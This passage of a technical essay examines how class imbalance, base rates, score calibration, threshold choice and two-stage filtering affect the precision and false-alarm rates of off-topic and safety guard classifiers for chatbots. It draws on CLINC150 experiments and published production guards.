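A boundary halfway between the two, at x = 1, misclassifies 16% of each class, or about 157 false alarms and 2 misses in these 1,000 messages. Moving the boundary to x = 3.3 gives less than one false alarm and about 9 misses. Total errors fall from 159 to fewer than 10, so training favours the boundary that lets through 90% of off-topic messages.

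Logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability p, moves its boundary in just this way. With enough data from these two curves, it learns

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2x − 2 + ln(π / (1 − π))

where π is the off-topic share of the training set. The boundary is where p equals the threshold.

| Off-topic share of training set | Boundary at threshold 0.5 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
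| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

AUC is 0.92 in every row because π appears only in the constant, which doesn't affect the order of the scores. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 moves the boundary in the last row back to 1.0.

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues simulated medical risk models with a true AUC of about 0.75 in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022). When 1% of the simulated patients had the condition, median recall at a threshold of 0.5 was 0%. The models could still rank patients by risk, but hardly any patient scored above 0.5.

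### Why the number of rare examples matters most

The table is for a guard that has learned the two curves perfectly. In practice, a guard has to estimate them, and the smaller class limits how accurate the estimate can be. For example, the variance of the estimated distance between the two class averages is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ is the number of off-topic examples and n₀ the number of on-topic ones. With 100 off-topic and 15,000 on-topic examples, doubling the off-topic examples reduces the variance by 50%, while doubling the on-topic ones reduces it by only 0.3%.

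Wang (2020) proved in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that when one class is very rare, the variance of a logistic regression model's learned weights is inversely proportional to the number of rare examples and hardly depends on the total number of examples.

Juba and Le (2019), in *Precision-Recall versus Accuracy and the Role of Large Data Sets*, reached a similar conclusion for any type of classifier with a finite VC dimension. Let μ be the share of messages that are off-topic, and let ε be the larger of the classifier's shortfalls from 100% precision and 100% recall. They prove that if precision is above 50%, the classifier's overall error rate is between με and 3με. A developer who wants 90% precision and 90% recall when 1% of messages are off-topic therefore needs an overall error rate of at most 0.3%, and a rate of 0.1% guarantees both.

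If some classifier of the chosen type makes no errors, the number of examples needed grows with one over the error rate, as in the earlier bound. Putting με in place of the error rate gives

n ≈ C × (d + ln(1/δ)) / (με)

Halving the off-topic share doubles the number of messages the developer has to collect, but the number of off-topic messages among them, μn, stays the same.

Juba and Le warn against counting only the rare examples, because it also takes common ones to rule out classifiers that raise too many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 messages are off-topic, a classifier with 90% precision and recall catches 9 of them and raises one false alarm among the 990 on-topic messages. A few hundred on-topic examples are too few to show whether a classifier's false alarm rate is that low.

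One study compared using more data with methods for balancing the classes. In one test, a nearest-neighbour classifier had to pick out the letter A from other letters, which were 24 times as common. With 2,000 training examples, its precision was 0.95 and its recall 0.96. Discarding examples of the other letters raised recall to nearly 1 but reduced precision to 0.26. Using 16,000 examples instead raised both to 0.99.

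### The CLINC150 experiment

The best-known test of this problem on chatbot queries is CLINC150, the dataset that Larson and colleagues built in 2019 around an assistant with 150 intents. Its main training set has 15,000 on-topic queries, 100 for each intent, but only 100 off-topic queries. The test set has 4,500 on-topic queries and 1,000 off-topic ones.

The off-topic queries resemble things a user might ask, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Some were failed attempts to write an on-topic query. Others came from prompts based on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, and no prompt contributed more than four queries. Larson and colleagues kept each worker's on-topic queries together in one part of the data, and did the same with each prompt's off-topic queries, so near-copies of training queries couldn't make the test too easy.

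The researchers trained seven classifiers to choose among the 150 intents and a 151st class for everything off-topic. BERT, a 2018 language model that they fine-tuned for the task, was the best at recognising intents. They also made three variants of the training set.

| Training set | On-topic queries | Off-topic queries | BERT, accuracy on intents | BERT, off-topic recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
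| Full | 15,000 | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Small | 7,500 | 100 | 96.4% | 40.9% |
| Imbalanced | 25 to 100 per intent | 100 | 96.3% | 43.8% |
| More off-topic | 15,000 | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |

Adding 150 off-topic queries, 1% of the training set, raised BERT's recall on off-topic queries by 19 points and barely changed its accuracy at matching on-topic queries to intents. Blocking an on-topic query counted as an error in that accuracy figure, so BERT blocked at most 3.3% of on-topic queries.

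The number of off-topic examples evidently mattered more than their ratio to on-topic ones, although Larson and colleagues attribute the higher recall to a larger proportion of off-topic queries. The "small" set, which has half the on-topic queries, has one off-topic query for every 75 on-topic ones. The set with 250 off-topic queries has a similar ratio, one for every 60, but BERT's recall was 18 points higher with it. All seven classifiers did better with that set than with the small one, though one gained less than 2 points. The ratio had some effect on simpler classifiers such as FastText, which averages word embeddings. Its recall rose from 9.7% to 23.2% when the on-topic queries were halved.

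BERT caught more off-topic queries when the system used the 100 off-topic examples only to set a confidence threshold. BERT learned the 150 intents alone, and the system blocked a query if BERT's confidence in its best guess was below the threshold. Recall on the full set was 52.3%, compared with 40.3% when BERT learned off-topic as a class. The method was unreliable for some other classifiers. Rasa, an open-source chatbot toolkit, had 31.2% recall with the full set and 1% with the small set.

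Larson and colleagues also tried balancing the classes for a separate on-topic/off-topic classifier that ran before the intent classifier. When they cut the on-topic queries from 15,000 to 1,000 and kept the 250 off-topic ones, BERT's recall was 46.5%. When they kept all 15,000 and added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the off-topic class, it was 40.4%. Both are well below the 59.2% BERT reached on the unbalanced data with 151 classes.

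The Wikipedia sentences balanced the class sizes but added little information about what users ask. They made up 98% of the off-topic class, and a classifier can recognise nearly all of them by their encyclopaedic style. The 250 real queries still had little influence on training. However, adding the sentences gave three simpler classifiers higher recall than discarding on-topic queries did.

Real off-topic queries take a lot of work to collect, however. Only 69% of the workers' attempts were usable, so getting 250 queries takes about 360 attempts, plus an expert's time to check them. A developer who skipped the check would mislabel almost a third of the off-topic class.

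### Newer models on the same queries

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) repeated the test with RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models. RoBERTa was trained on the version with 250 off-topic queries. Claude had only a list of the intents, with no training examples. The last two columns below are calculated from the recall and F1 reported in the paper.

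| Model | Accuracy on intents | Off-topic recall | Off-topic F1 | Misses (of 1,000) | False alarms (of 4,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.0% | 58.1% | 0.730 | 419 | about 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 89.2% | 85.6% | 0.850 | 144 | about 158 |

RoBERTa's recall is almost the same as BERT's in 2019, so a better encoder of this kind didn't make up for the shortage of off-topic examples. Rodrigues and Vas credit Claude's higher recall to its knowledge of the world. Some of the difference is probably due to how readily each model blocks a query. Off-topic queries made up 1.6% of RoBERTa's training set but 18% of the test set, so RoBERTa blocked too few queries. Its false-positive rate was only 0.2%, compared with Claude's 3.5%. A lower threshold for blocking would have raised RoBERTa's recall, but Rodrigues and Vas don't report by how much. Claude may also have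 seen some of these queries before, because they have been public since 2019.

Alekseev, Solomatin and colleagues (2025) offer more evidence for tuning the threshold in *AutoIntent*. Their tool automatically selects an embedding model, a classifier and a threshold. It had an off-topic F1 of 0.768 on CLINC150, while AutoGluon, a similar tool that treated off-topic as one more class, scored 0.485. The two tools were about equally accurate on the intents. The researchers credit the tuned thresholds for the difference, but the tools also use different classifiers, and RoBERTa scored 0.730 even with off-topic as an extra class.

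Language models have done worse on queries from working chatbots. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) tested seven models on six such datasets, and the highest average off-topic recall was 0.641. Those models are now old, but the intents in these datasets also varied much more in breadth than those in CLINC150. In a controlled test, the models got worse at detecting off-topic queries as the intents became broader and more numerous.

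### Discarding, copying and weighting

A developer who can't get more off-topic examples can give the existing ones more influence on training. Undersampling discards on-topic examples until the classes are closer in size. Oversampling copies off-topic ones, and a variant called SMOTE creates artificial points between an off-topic example and its nearest off-topic neighbours. Class weights increase the penalty for errors on off-topic examples.

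All of these move the boundary back towards the on-topic class, which reduces misses and increases false alarms. They also make the score overstate the probability that a message is off-topic. In logistic regression, giving off-topic examples a weight of w multiplies the predicted odds by about w. If the weight is 99, a message with a 1% chance of being off-topic scores 0.5, and one with a 10% chance scores 0.92.

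Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE on data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. AUC was between 0.79 and 0.80 with or without resampling. At a threshold of 0.5, the models trained without resampling caught about 30% of the malignant tumours and wrongly flagged 4% of the benign ones. With resampling, they caught 69–75% and wrongly flagged 22–26%. The models trained without resampling gave results in the same range when the threshold was lowered to 0.192, the malignant share of the training set.

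The resampled models overestimated the odds of cancer by a factor of about four, so a patient with a 20% risk would get a score near 50%. In the simulations where 1% of cases were positive, the factor was 90 or more. Undersampling also often lowered AUC, particularly when the original data had few positive cases, because it discarded most of the negative cases.

These results cover only logistic regression. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a study of deaths after heart surgery, cites other work in which resampling improved the apparent ranking for some machine-learning methods but often made them overestimate risk. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues didn't test class weights either, but a review, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, describes a suicide model that gave the rare class 124 times the weight of the common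 one. This visibly affected the model's calibration, or how well its predicted risks matched actual frequencies.

Undersampling is useful when there are too many on-topic examples to store or process. Wang proves that the learned weights lose almost no precision if the remaining on-topic examples still greatly outnumber the off-topic ones. In the example of the two class averages, with 100 off-topic examples, cutting the on-topic examples from 15,000 to 1,000 raises the variance by only 9%, while cutting them to 100 doubles it. Wang also shows that if the developer keeps a fraction f of the on-topic examples, adding ln f to the classifier's constant b removes the inflation from the scores. Copying off-topic examples, by contrast, takes more computation and can make the learned weights less precise.

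### Making off-topic examples from on-topic ones

New off-topic examples can improve the ranking itself if they resemble what users send. Arora and colleagues made theirs by deleting keywords from on-topic training queries or replacing them with random strings. For the healthcare assistant, "How do I claim the dental subsidy?" might become "How do I claim the dental xqvt?", labelled off-topic. The altered query keeps the style of the original, so the classifier has to use the missing keyword to tell them apart.

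With these examples, SetFit's average off-topic recall on the six datasets rose from 0.378 to 0.489. Its overall F1 also rose, from 0.600 to 0.658, so it wasn't simply blocking more messages of every kind. The effect varied widely. Recall doubled for a shop selling fitness supplements, from 0.293 to 0.592, but fell from 0.798 to 0.665 for an online gaming company. On one set of shopping questions, recall was zero both before and after. Random strings are a poor substitute for real out-of-scope words, such as "solar" in place of "dental".

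In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) made off-topic examples from on-topic queries by changing the answer choices. They fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to pick the right intent from three descriptions or answer that none fitted. For each on-topic query, they made one example with the classifier's three best guesses and another with three wrong intents, for which the correct answer was "off-topic". Five queries per intent were enough for this fine-tuning.

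On 6,492 real user messages from the company's own chatbot, recall rose from 0.403 to 0.698 when the model handled every message. Precision barely changed, from 0.514 to 0.508, so about half of the blocked messages were still on-topic. Accuracy on the on-topic messages improved from 0.768 to 0.856, but it fell on all three public datasets, by up to 6 points.

Developers can create off-topic examples for any classifier that takes the scope description as an input by pairing existing questions with the scopes of other chatbots. For example, a question about dental subsidies is off-topic when paired with the scope of a tax chatbot. These pairs take little effort to make, but most are easy to classify because two scopes chosen at random rarely have much in common.

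If the developer adds enough invented off-topic examples to balance the classes, the guard's scores will be too high for traffic that is mostly on-topic. Changing the constant b may not fully correct this, because the invented examples differ from real off-topic messages in content as well as number.

### Offensive ads at Google

*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi et al., 2026) describes a safety classifier in production at Google with a much more severe imbalance. It checks whether an ad is offensive next to a particular search query, and blocks about one in 10,000 of the ads it checks. Like an off-topic guard's decision, its decision depends on both inputs. An ad for a "Night Out Dress" is normally harmless, but not when someone searches for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation.

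The original classifier learned only from human labels. Oversampling the rare offensive pairs helped little and often amplified label noise, since every copy of a mislabelled example repeats the error. Larger networks didn't help either, and often became more confident in wrong predictions.

To find more offensive examples, Kumar and colleagues then linked ads with similar images and landing pages into a network and spread the "offensive" label from known cases to their neighbours. This gave them a larger pool to draw borderline pairs from. People labelled several thousand of these pairs to help train a large Gemini model, which labelled millions more for the small classifier that runs in production.

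In a live experiment, the new system showed over 80% fewer offensive pairs without raising the false-positive rate. A separate Gemini model judged the pairs. Kumar and colleagues changed the training examples, the labels and the network together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the borderline examples contributed. But because the false-positive rate stayed the same, the improvement can't have come from just lowering the threshold.

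They also sampled from ads that existing filters had already rejected. The developer of the healthcare assistant should likewise sample from blocked messages. Otherwise, each retraining set will contain only the off-topic messages that the previous guard missed, and the new guard may stop catching the obvious ones.

### Learning from on-topic examples alone

A closed boundary drawn only from on-topic examples avoids the imbalance altogether. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, split each intent into two clusters, since people can phrase the same request in quite different ways. Each cluster gets a centroid and a radius:

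r = m + λs

Here m is the average distance from the cluster's examples to its centroid, and s is the standard deviation of those distances. The guard blocks a message that falls outside every cluster. Its reported off-topic F1 is higher than that of seven earlier methods on three datasets, including CLINC150.

The constant λ sets the balance between wrongly flagging on-topic messages and missing off-topic ones. If the distances followed a bell curve, a λ of 1 would leave 16% of a cluster's own examples outside its boundary, and a λ of 0.5, which Xu and colleagues used for CLINC150, would leave out 31%. Some of those examples would fall inside a neighbouring cluster, so the false-positive rate should be lower than these percentages. A developer still needs off-topic examples to choose λ well.

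Xu and colleagues found that off-topic F1 falls for every method as the number of known intents grows, and they attribute this to greater overlap between on-topic and off-topic queries. Their off-topic queries come from the intents left out of training, so more known intents mean fewer off-topic queries in the test. This may explain some of the fall, because F1 can drop even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. A guard with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.93 when three quarters of the test queries are off-topic, and 0.82 when one quarter are.

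With few on-topic examples, the shape of the boundary is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues measure closeness with a form of Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which on-topic messages naturally vary. The full form requires estimating how every pair of embedding values varies together, and this estimate is unreliable with only a handful of examples. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tested ways to stabilise it. With five examples per intent on a dataset called ROSTD, the best method raised AUC from 0.85 to 0.94 and cut the false-positive rate at 95% recall from 36% to 19%. This is a large gain without new labels, but the classifier would still block nearly one in five on-topic messages.

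### When on-topic examples are enough

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that learning to detect unseen classes from known ones alone is impossible in general when the two overlap. Learning here means getting ever closer to the lowest possible error as the training set grows, whatever the unseen classes turn out to be. The paper extends their earlier *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022).

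On-topic examples alone can't determine whether a guard should block a vague message such as "How do I apply?" Some users of the healthcare assistant who send it mean a subsidy, while others mean a passport. The guard should let the message through if off-topic users rarely send it, but block it if they send it constantly. The on-topic training set is identical in both cases, so a method that learns only from that set handles the message the same way in both and is wrong in one.

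In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that learning to detect off-topic messages can remain impossible even if no message could belong to both classes. Off-topic messages might lie arbitrarily close to on-topic ones, and a finite set of on-topic examples can't show exactly where the on-topic region ends. A finite VC dimension guarantees that a classifier can learn from examples of both classes, but not from on-topic examples alone.

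A guard can learn to detect off-topic messages if every one of them is more than a distance τ from every on-topic message. It can then accept anything within τ of an on-topic training example and block the rest. This rule never misses an off-topic message, and its false alarms disappear as the examples fill the on-topic region. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable without a fixed gap if the density of either class changes smoothly enough.

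For a healthcare assistant, Python requests are probably different enough from healthcare questions that a guard could learn to block them by training on healthcare questions alone. Questions about pension law or sick pay may be too similar for this to work, and more on-topic examples can't establish which of them the guard should block. A developer with a small labelling budget should therefore spend it on off-topic messages from neighbouring subjects.

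## False alarms and misses when off-topic messages are rare

A guard with high recall and a low false-positive rate can still be wrong about most of the messages it blocks if off-topic messages are rare. When nearly all messages are on-topic, a false-positive rate of 1% can produce more false alarms than there are off-topic messages. Better training data can lower a guard's error rates, but it doesn't change how often users go off-topic.

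### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Out of N messages, bN are off-topic and the guard catches R of those. The other (1 − b)N are on-topic and the guard wrongly blocks F of those. N cancels out, which leaves

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

Here is what a guard with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate does with 100,000 messages:

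| Base rate | Off-topic messages | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 980 | 66% |
| 0.2% | 200 | 190 | 10 | 998 | 16% |

From the second-to-last row to the last, the number of false alarms hardly changes, but the guard catches only a tenth as many off-topic messages. Half of its blocks are wrong when the base rate is about 1%. Any guard with high recall will be wrong in about half of its blocks when the base rate roughly equals its false-positive rate.

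Improving recall raises precision only slightly. If 2% of messages are off-topic, perfect recall would raise precision from 66% to 67%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 79%.

These error rates are roughly those of the Singapore bi-encoder on GPT-4o's messages. Chua and colleagues don't report its false-positive rate, so the 1% is calculated from their rounded precision. A precision reported as 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which gives a false-positive rate between 0.5% and 1.4%. At a 2% base rate, precision would then be between 57% and 80%, even if the guard does as well on real messages as on synthetic ones.

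### The argument's origin in intrusion detection

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare the detected event is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the idea to software that watches computer logs for break-ins. It uses the hypothetical example of a small site that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions. Each intrusion affects ten records, so only 20 of the million records are worth an alarm.

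In Axelsson's intrusion-detection example, 20 of a million records come from intrusions. If a detector flags all 20 and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the rest, it raises about 10 false alarms, so about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less. With the false-positive rate kept at one in 100,000, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

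Axelsson worried that a security officer who kept checking alarms and finding nothing would learn to ignore them. There were no experiments on this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

An off-topic guard usually blocks messages without such an officer, and users bear the false alarms. The false-positive rate is what matters to users, because the guard turns away 1% of proper questions whether the base rate is 2% or 0.2%. Precision matters more to the developer, who has to decide whether the guard is worth having. At a base rate of 0.2%, the healthcare assistant's guard would stop 190 requests for things like Python code and turn away 998 questions about healthcare policy. If a miss wastes only a little computation, the chatbot is probably better off without the guard.

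*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is costly, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. Similarly, a chatbot could ask what the user meant after one suspicious message and refuse only after a second.

### What operators have published

Operators seldom publish the off-topic share of their traffic. In the *Fence* test at JPMorgan Chase, 23% of the real queries were off-topic, although the share in the bank's traffic may have been different. If 23% of messages were off-topic, a guard with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 97%.

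Harmful content can be far rarer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns with that model's output would potentially violate the harassment policy. To produce the estimate, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each of a set of recent real conversations, then labelled the replies automatically. The estimate covers one kind of harm and ignores OpenAI's other safeguards, and OpenAI warns that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. If a classifier with the same error rates screened for content this rare, only 5% of its flags would be correct.

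The best published error rates for an off-topic guard in use come from Uber. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that checks messages to and from the company's customer-facing agents against a written list of permitted requests. The paper reports that in production the model blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and lets through fewer than 2% of those it should block, which include attacks as well as off-topic requests. It doesn't give the share of traffic that the model should block. If that share were 2% and the error rates were 1% and 2%, a third of the blocked messages would be legitimate.

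Pal and colleagues warn that a guard's block rate isn't an error rate, because more blocks could mean more off-topic messages or more false alarms, and only labelled messages can show which. To get labels, Uber has a stronger model judge a sample of messages without seeing the guard's decisions. Independent reviewers then decide the labels for messages where the model and the guard disagree, and for some where they agree.

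On Uber's own benchmark, the guard did worse than in production, with a false-positive rate of 3.6% and a miss rate of 4.7%. The benchmark includes deliberately difficult messages, such as requests that would be fine for a different agent.

Safety classifiers have similar or higher false-positive rates. *PGuard* (2026) reports that its variants blocked, on average, 3.69% to 5.05% of harmless text queries in real traffic. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a false-positive rate on chatbot replies of 4.3% on one test set and 56.3% on another, so a published rate may not hold for a different chatbot.

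### Correcting the score for the base rate

A guard trained on equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic messages produces scores suited to traffic that is half off-topic. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, explain how to correct such scores without retraining. If π is the off-topic share of the training set, b is the off-topic share of traffic and p is the guard's score, the corrected score is

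p′ = (b/π)p / [(b/π)p + ((1 − b)/(1 − π))(1 − p)]

Suppose π is 50%, b is 2% and a message scores 0.9. The numerator is 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036, and the other term in the denominator is 1.96 × 0.1 = 0.196. The corrected score is 0.036 / 0.232, or about 0.16, so the message is probably on-topic despite its high original score. A message needs an original score of 0.98 to have an even chance of being off-topic.

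The formula follows from Bayes' theorem. When half the messages are off-topic, a score of 0.9 means the odds that a message is off-topic are 9 to 1. When only 2% are off-topic, there are 49 on-topic messages for every off-topic one, so the odds are 49 times lower, or 9 to 49.

The correction assumes that the proportions of on-topic and off-topic messages differ from those in training, but that the kinds of message within each group are the same. It also requires the original scores to be accurate probabilities. Chua and colleagues found that their cross-encoder's scores matched the actual off-topic frequencies well, but they checked this on balanced synthetic data. Its corrected scores would therefore be only a rough guide for real messages.

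The developer may not know b. One way to estimate it starts from the share of messages the guard blocks, s, which equals bR + (1 − b)F. Rearranging gives

b = (s − F) / (R − F)

If the guard blocks 2.88% of messages, with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, then b, the share of messages that are off-topic, is 2%. But if the false-positive rate on real traffic is 2%, b is only about 0.9%. When off-topic messages are about as rare as false alarms, a small error in the false-positive rate causes a large error in the estimate of b.

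Saerens and colleagues propose estimating b from the scores. The developer guesses b, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as the new guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. They tested this on artificial data with a small neural network trained on 500 examples of each class. When one class made up 10% of the test data, their method estimated 14.7%, compared with 18.1% from the share of positive verdicts. Their estimate was too high, but correcting the scores with it raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got with the true share.

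At 10%, the smallest share in that experiment, the better estimate was already almost 50% too high. A developer who expects a base rate near 2% should probably estimate it by labeling a random sample of messages instead.

### Choosing the threshold

Correcting the scores doesn't change their order, so the developer still has to decide where to draw the line. Suppose on-topic and off-topic scores follow two bell curves, spaced so that one threshold gives 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Moving the threshold then has these effects on 100,000 messages, of which 2% are off-topic:

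| False-positive rate | Recall | False alarms | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 4,900 | 20 | 29% |
| 1% | 95% | 980 | 100 | 66% |
| 0.5% | 92% | 490 | 163 | 79% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 98 | 378 | 94% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 10 | 801 | 99% |

The best row depends on the cost of each error. Let A be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If a message has a probability p′ of being off-topic, blocking it costs A(1 − p′) on average and letting it through costs Mp′. The guard should therefore block the message when

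p′ > A / (A + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold on the corrected score is 0.5, and the row with a 0.1% false-positive rate has the least total harm of the five. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.09 and the 1% row has the least total harm. If a false alarm is ten times as harmful as a miss, the threshold rises to 0.91 and the 0.01% row has the least.

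If 2% of traffic is off-topic, a guard that was trained on balanced data and blocks at an uncorrected score of 0.5 will block messages with as little as a 2% chance of being off-topic. That makes sense only if a miss is at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm. This could be true for a chatbot that might give out medical advice, but it seems unlikely for one that might write a free Python program.

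Many developers can't quantify the harm done by a false alarm or a miss, but they may know how many false alarms they can accept. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, took this approach with a safety classifier, choosing for each model the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of safe items. They advise users to treat the default of 0.5 as a starting point and pick a threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

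A threshold chosen on other people's data can fail completely. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a risk score for whole conversations that flagged all 120 ordinary chats in a sample when its threshold was set on one dataset, and none of about 1,000 when it was set on another. The developer also needs separate messages to measure the result, because a threshold tuned on the test set will look better than it is. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tunes its thresholds on its evaluation data and calls the resulting values exploratory for this reason.

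Some guards have no adjustable threshold. Uber's guard outputs a single word, "allow" or "block", so its developers have to change the instructions or the model instead. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to the list of permitted ones, the miss rate on their benchmark fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. If 2% of 100,000 messages were off-topic, this change would prevent 54 misses and cause about 4,500 more false alarms.

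The deployed model let through 5% of ordinary off-topic messages and blocked 1% of a random sample of legitimate ones. A slower alternative let through 1% of the off-topic messages and blocked 4% of the legitimate ones. If 2% of messages were off-topic, the slower model would have produced 80 fewer misses but 2,940 more false alarms per 100,000 messages.

### Recall at strict thresholds

When off-topic messages are rare, a useful guard needs a very low false-positive rate. An F1 score at the default threshold doesn't show whether the guard can reach that rate without losing most of its recall. The table compares two pairs of safety models with similar F1 scores. In each pair, the second model reasons in writing before giving its verdict.

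| Model | F1 | False-positive limit | Recall at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 0.829 | 1% | 44.8% |
| GuardReasoner | 0.821 | 1% | 10.1% |
| Iris Content Guard | 0.888 | 5% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.885 | 5% | 46.6% |

The first pair comes from Na, who used the probability of the "harmful" verdict as GuardReasoner's score. With a 1% false-positive rate and a 2% base rate, LeanGuard's precision would be 48% and GuardReasoner's 17%. The second pair, from Ovalle and colleagues, covers users' requests. Their classifier probably had an advantage because they tested on their own benchmark and wrote the policy it had learned, but DeepSeek's F1 score at its default threshold was almost as high.

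Both papers attribute the gap to scores that cluster near 0 and 1. The developer can adjust the threshold for extreme scores as long as they are in the right order, but this doesn't work when wrong verdicts get scores as extreme as right ones. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 5% of on-topic messages and gives them all 0.99, the same score as most of the off-topic messages it catches. No threshold can reduce the false-positive rate to 1% without also letting those off-topic messages through. If the guard had given its mistakes scores of 0.6 to 0.8 instead, a threshold just above 0.8 would have removed them.

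In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) traced how reasoning produces such confident mistakes by stopping models partway through and measuring the probability of each verdict. For one harmless message, the probability of an "unsafe" verdict rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. The average probability across false alarms rose steadily in every setting they examined.

At a 1% false-positive rate, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the GuardReasoner data caught 40.0% of harmful texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. The reasoning version caught 32.2% at a 3% false-positive rate and 46.0% at 5%. At its default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9% but also flagged 15.3% of the safe texts.

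Reasoning can also help at strict thresholds. Chegini and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if a source document supported an answer. On questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers at a 1% false-positive rate with reasoning and 26.6% without it. With reasoning, its default false-positive rate on that dataset was only 2.4%, so there were few confident mistakes to limit detection at the stricter threshold.

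Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works worse than reading the probability it assigns to its verdict. At a 1% false-positive rate on the safety tests, QwQ-32B's stated confidence gave an average recall of 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, while its verdict probabilities gave 30.6% and 16.8%. Stated confidence takes only a few distinct values, so many messages are tied and no threshold can separate them. A developer whose prompted off-topic guard returns only a stated confidence may find no threshold that gives an acceptable false-positive rate.

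### A cheap filter followed by a stronger check

A developer can also reduce false alarms by running a filter that uses little compute on every message, having a stronger classifier check the messages it flags, and blocking only those that both flag. Suppose the filter uses the loosest threshold in the earlier table, with 99% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. If 2% of 100,000 messages are off-topic, it flags 1,980 off-topic messages and 4,900 on-topic ones. The stronger classifier, with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, then has to check only 6,880 messages, about 7% of the traffic. Because 29% of these messages are off-topic, compared with 2% of all traffic, its flags are much more likely to be correct.

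If the two classifiers make independent errors, their false-positive rates multiply, and so do their recalls. The stronger check wrongly blocks 1% of the 4,900 on-topic messages that reach it, or 49, whereas it would block 980 if it read all the traffic. Combined recall is about 94%, so the two together catch 1,881 off-topic messages, compared with 1,900 for the stronger check alone. Precision rises from 66% to 97%.

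The two classifiers' errors are seldom independent, because both tend to misclassify unusual on-topic messages. In the worst case, all 980 false alarms that the stronger check would raise on its own are among the 4,900 on-topic messages the first filter flags. The stronger check then wrongly blocks 20% of those messages instead of 1%, so the first filter reduces computation but prevents no false alarms. If the stronger check wrongly blocks 10% of them, there are 490 false alarms and precision is 79%.

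Shared errors do less harm to recall. If the stronger check misses the same 20 off-topic messages as the lightweight filter, overall recall stays at 95%.

Two classifiers are most likely to share errors if they learned from the same labels or use the same unclear scope description. A second check helps more if it has information that the first filter lacks. For example, summaries of several conversations made it possible to clear the false alarms from Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

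Even a single model can make partly different errors when it works in different ways. When Chegini and colleagues averaged QwQ-32B's scores with and without reasoning, recall on the COVID-19 questions rose to 79.2%, compared with 70.6% and 26.6% in the separate modes. This was a different task, and averaging scores isn't the same as running one check after another, but the result suggests that a second check by the same model can help.

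The developer can measure the overlap in false positives by giving the stronger check on-topic messages that the first filter has flagged. The calculation should use the share of these messages that the stronger check also blocks. The stronger check's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic will usually be too low, because the flagged messages are harder to classify than average.

Blocking a message when either of two classifiers flags it reduces misses but increases false alarms. If each classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent, the pair would miss only 0.25% of off-topic messages but block about 2% of on-topic ones. At a 2% base rate, using both classifiers instead of one would prevent 95 misses and add about 970 false alarms per 100,000 messages.

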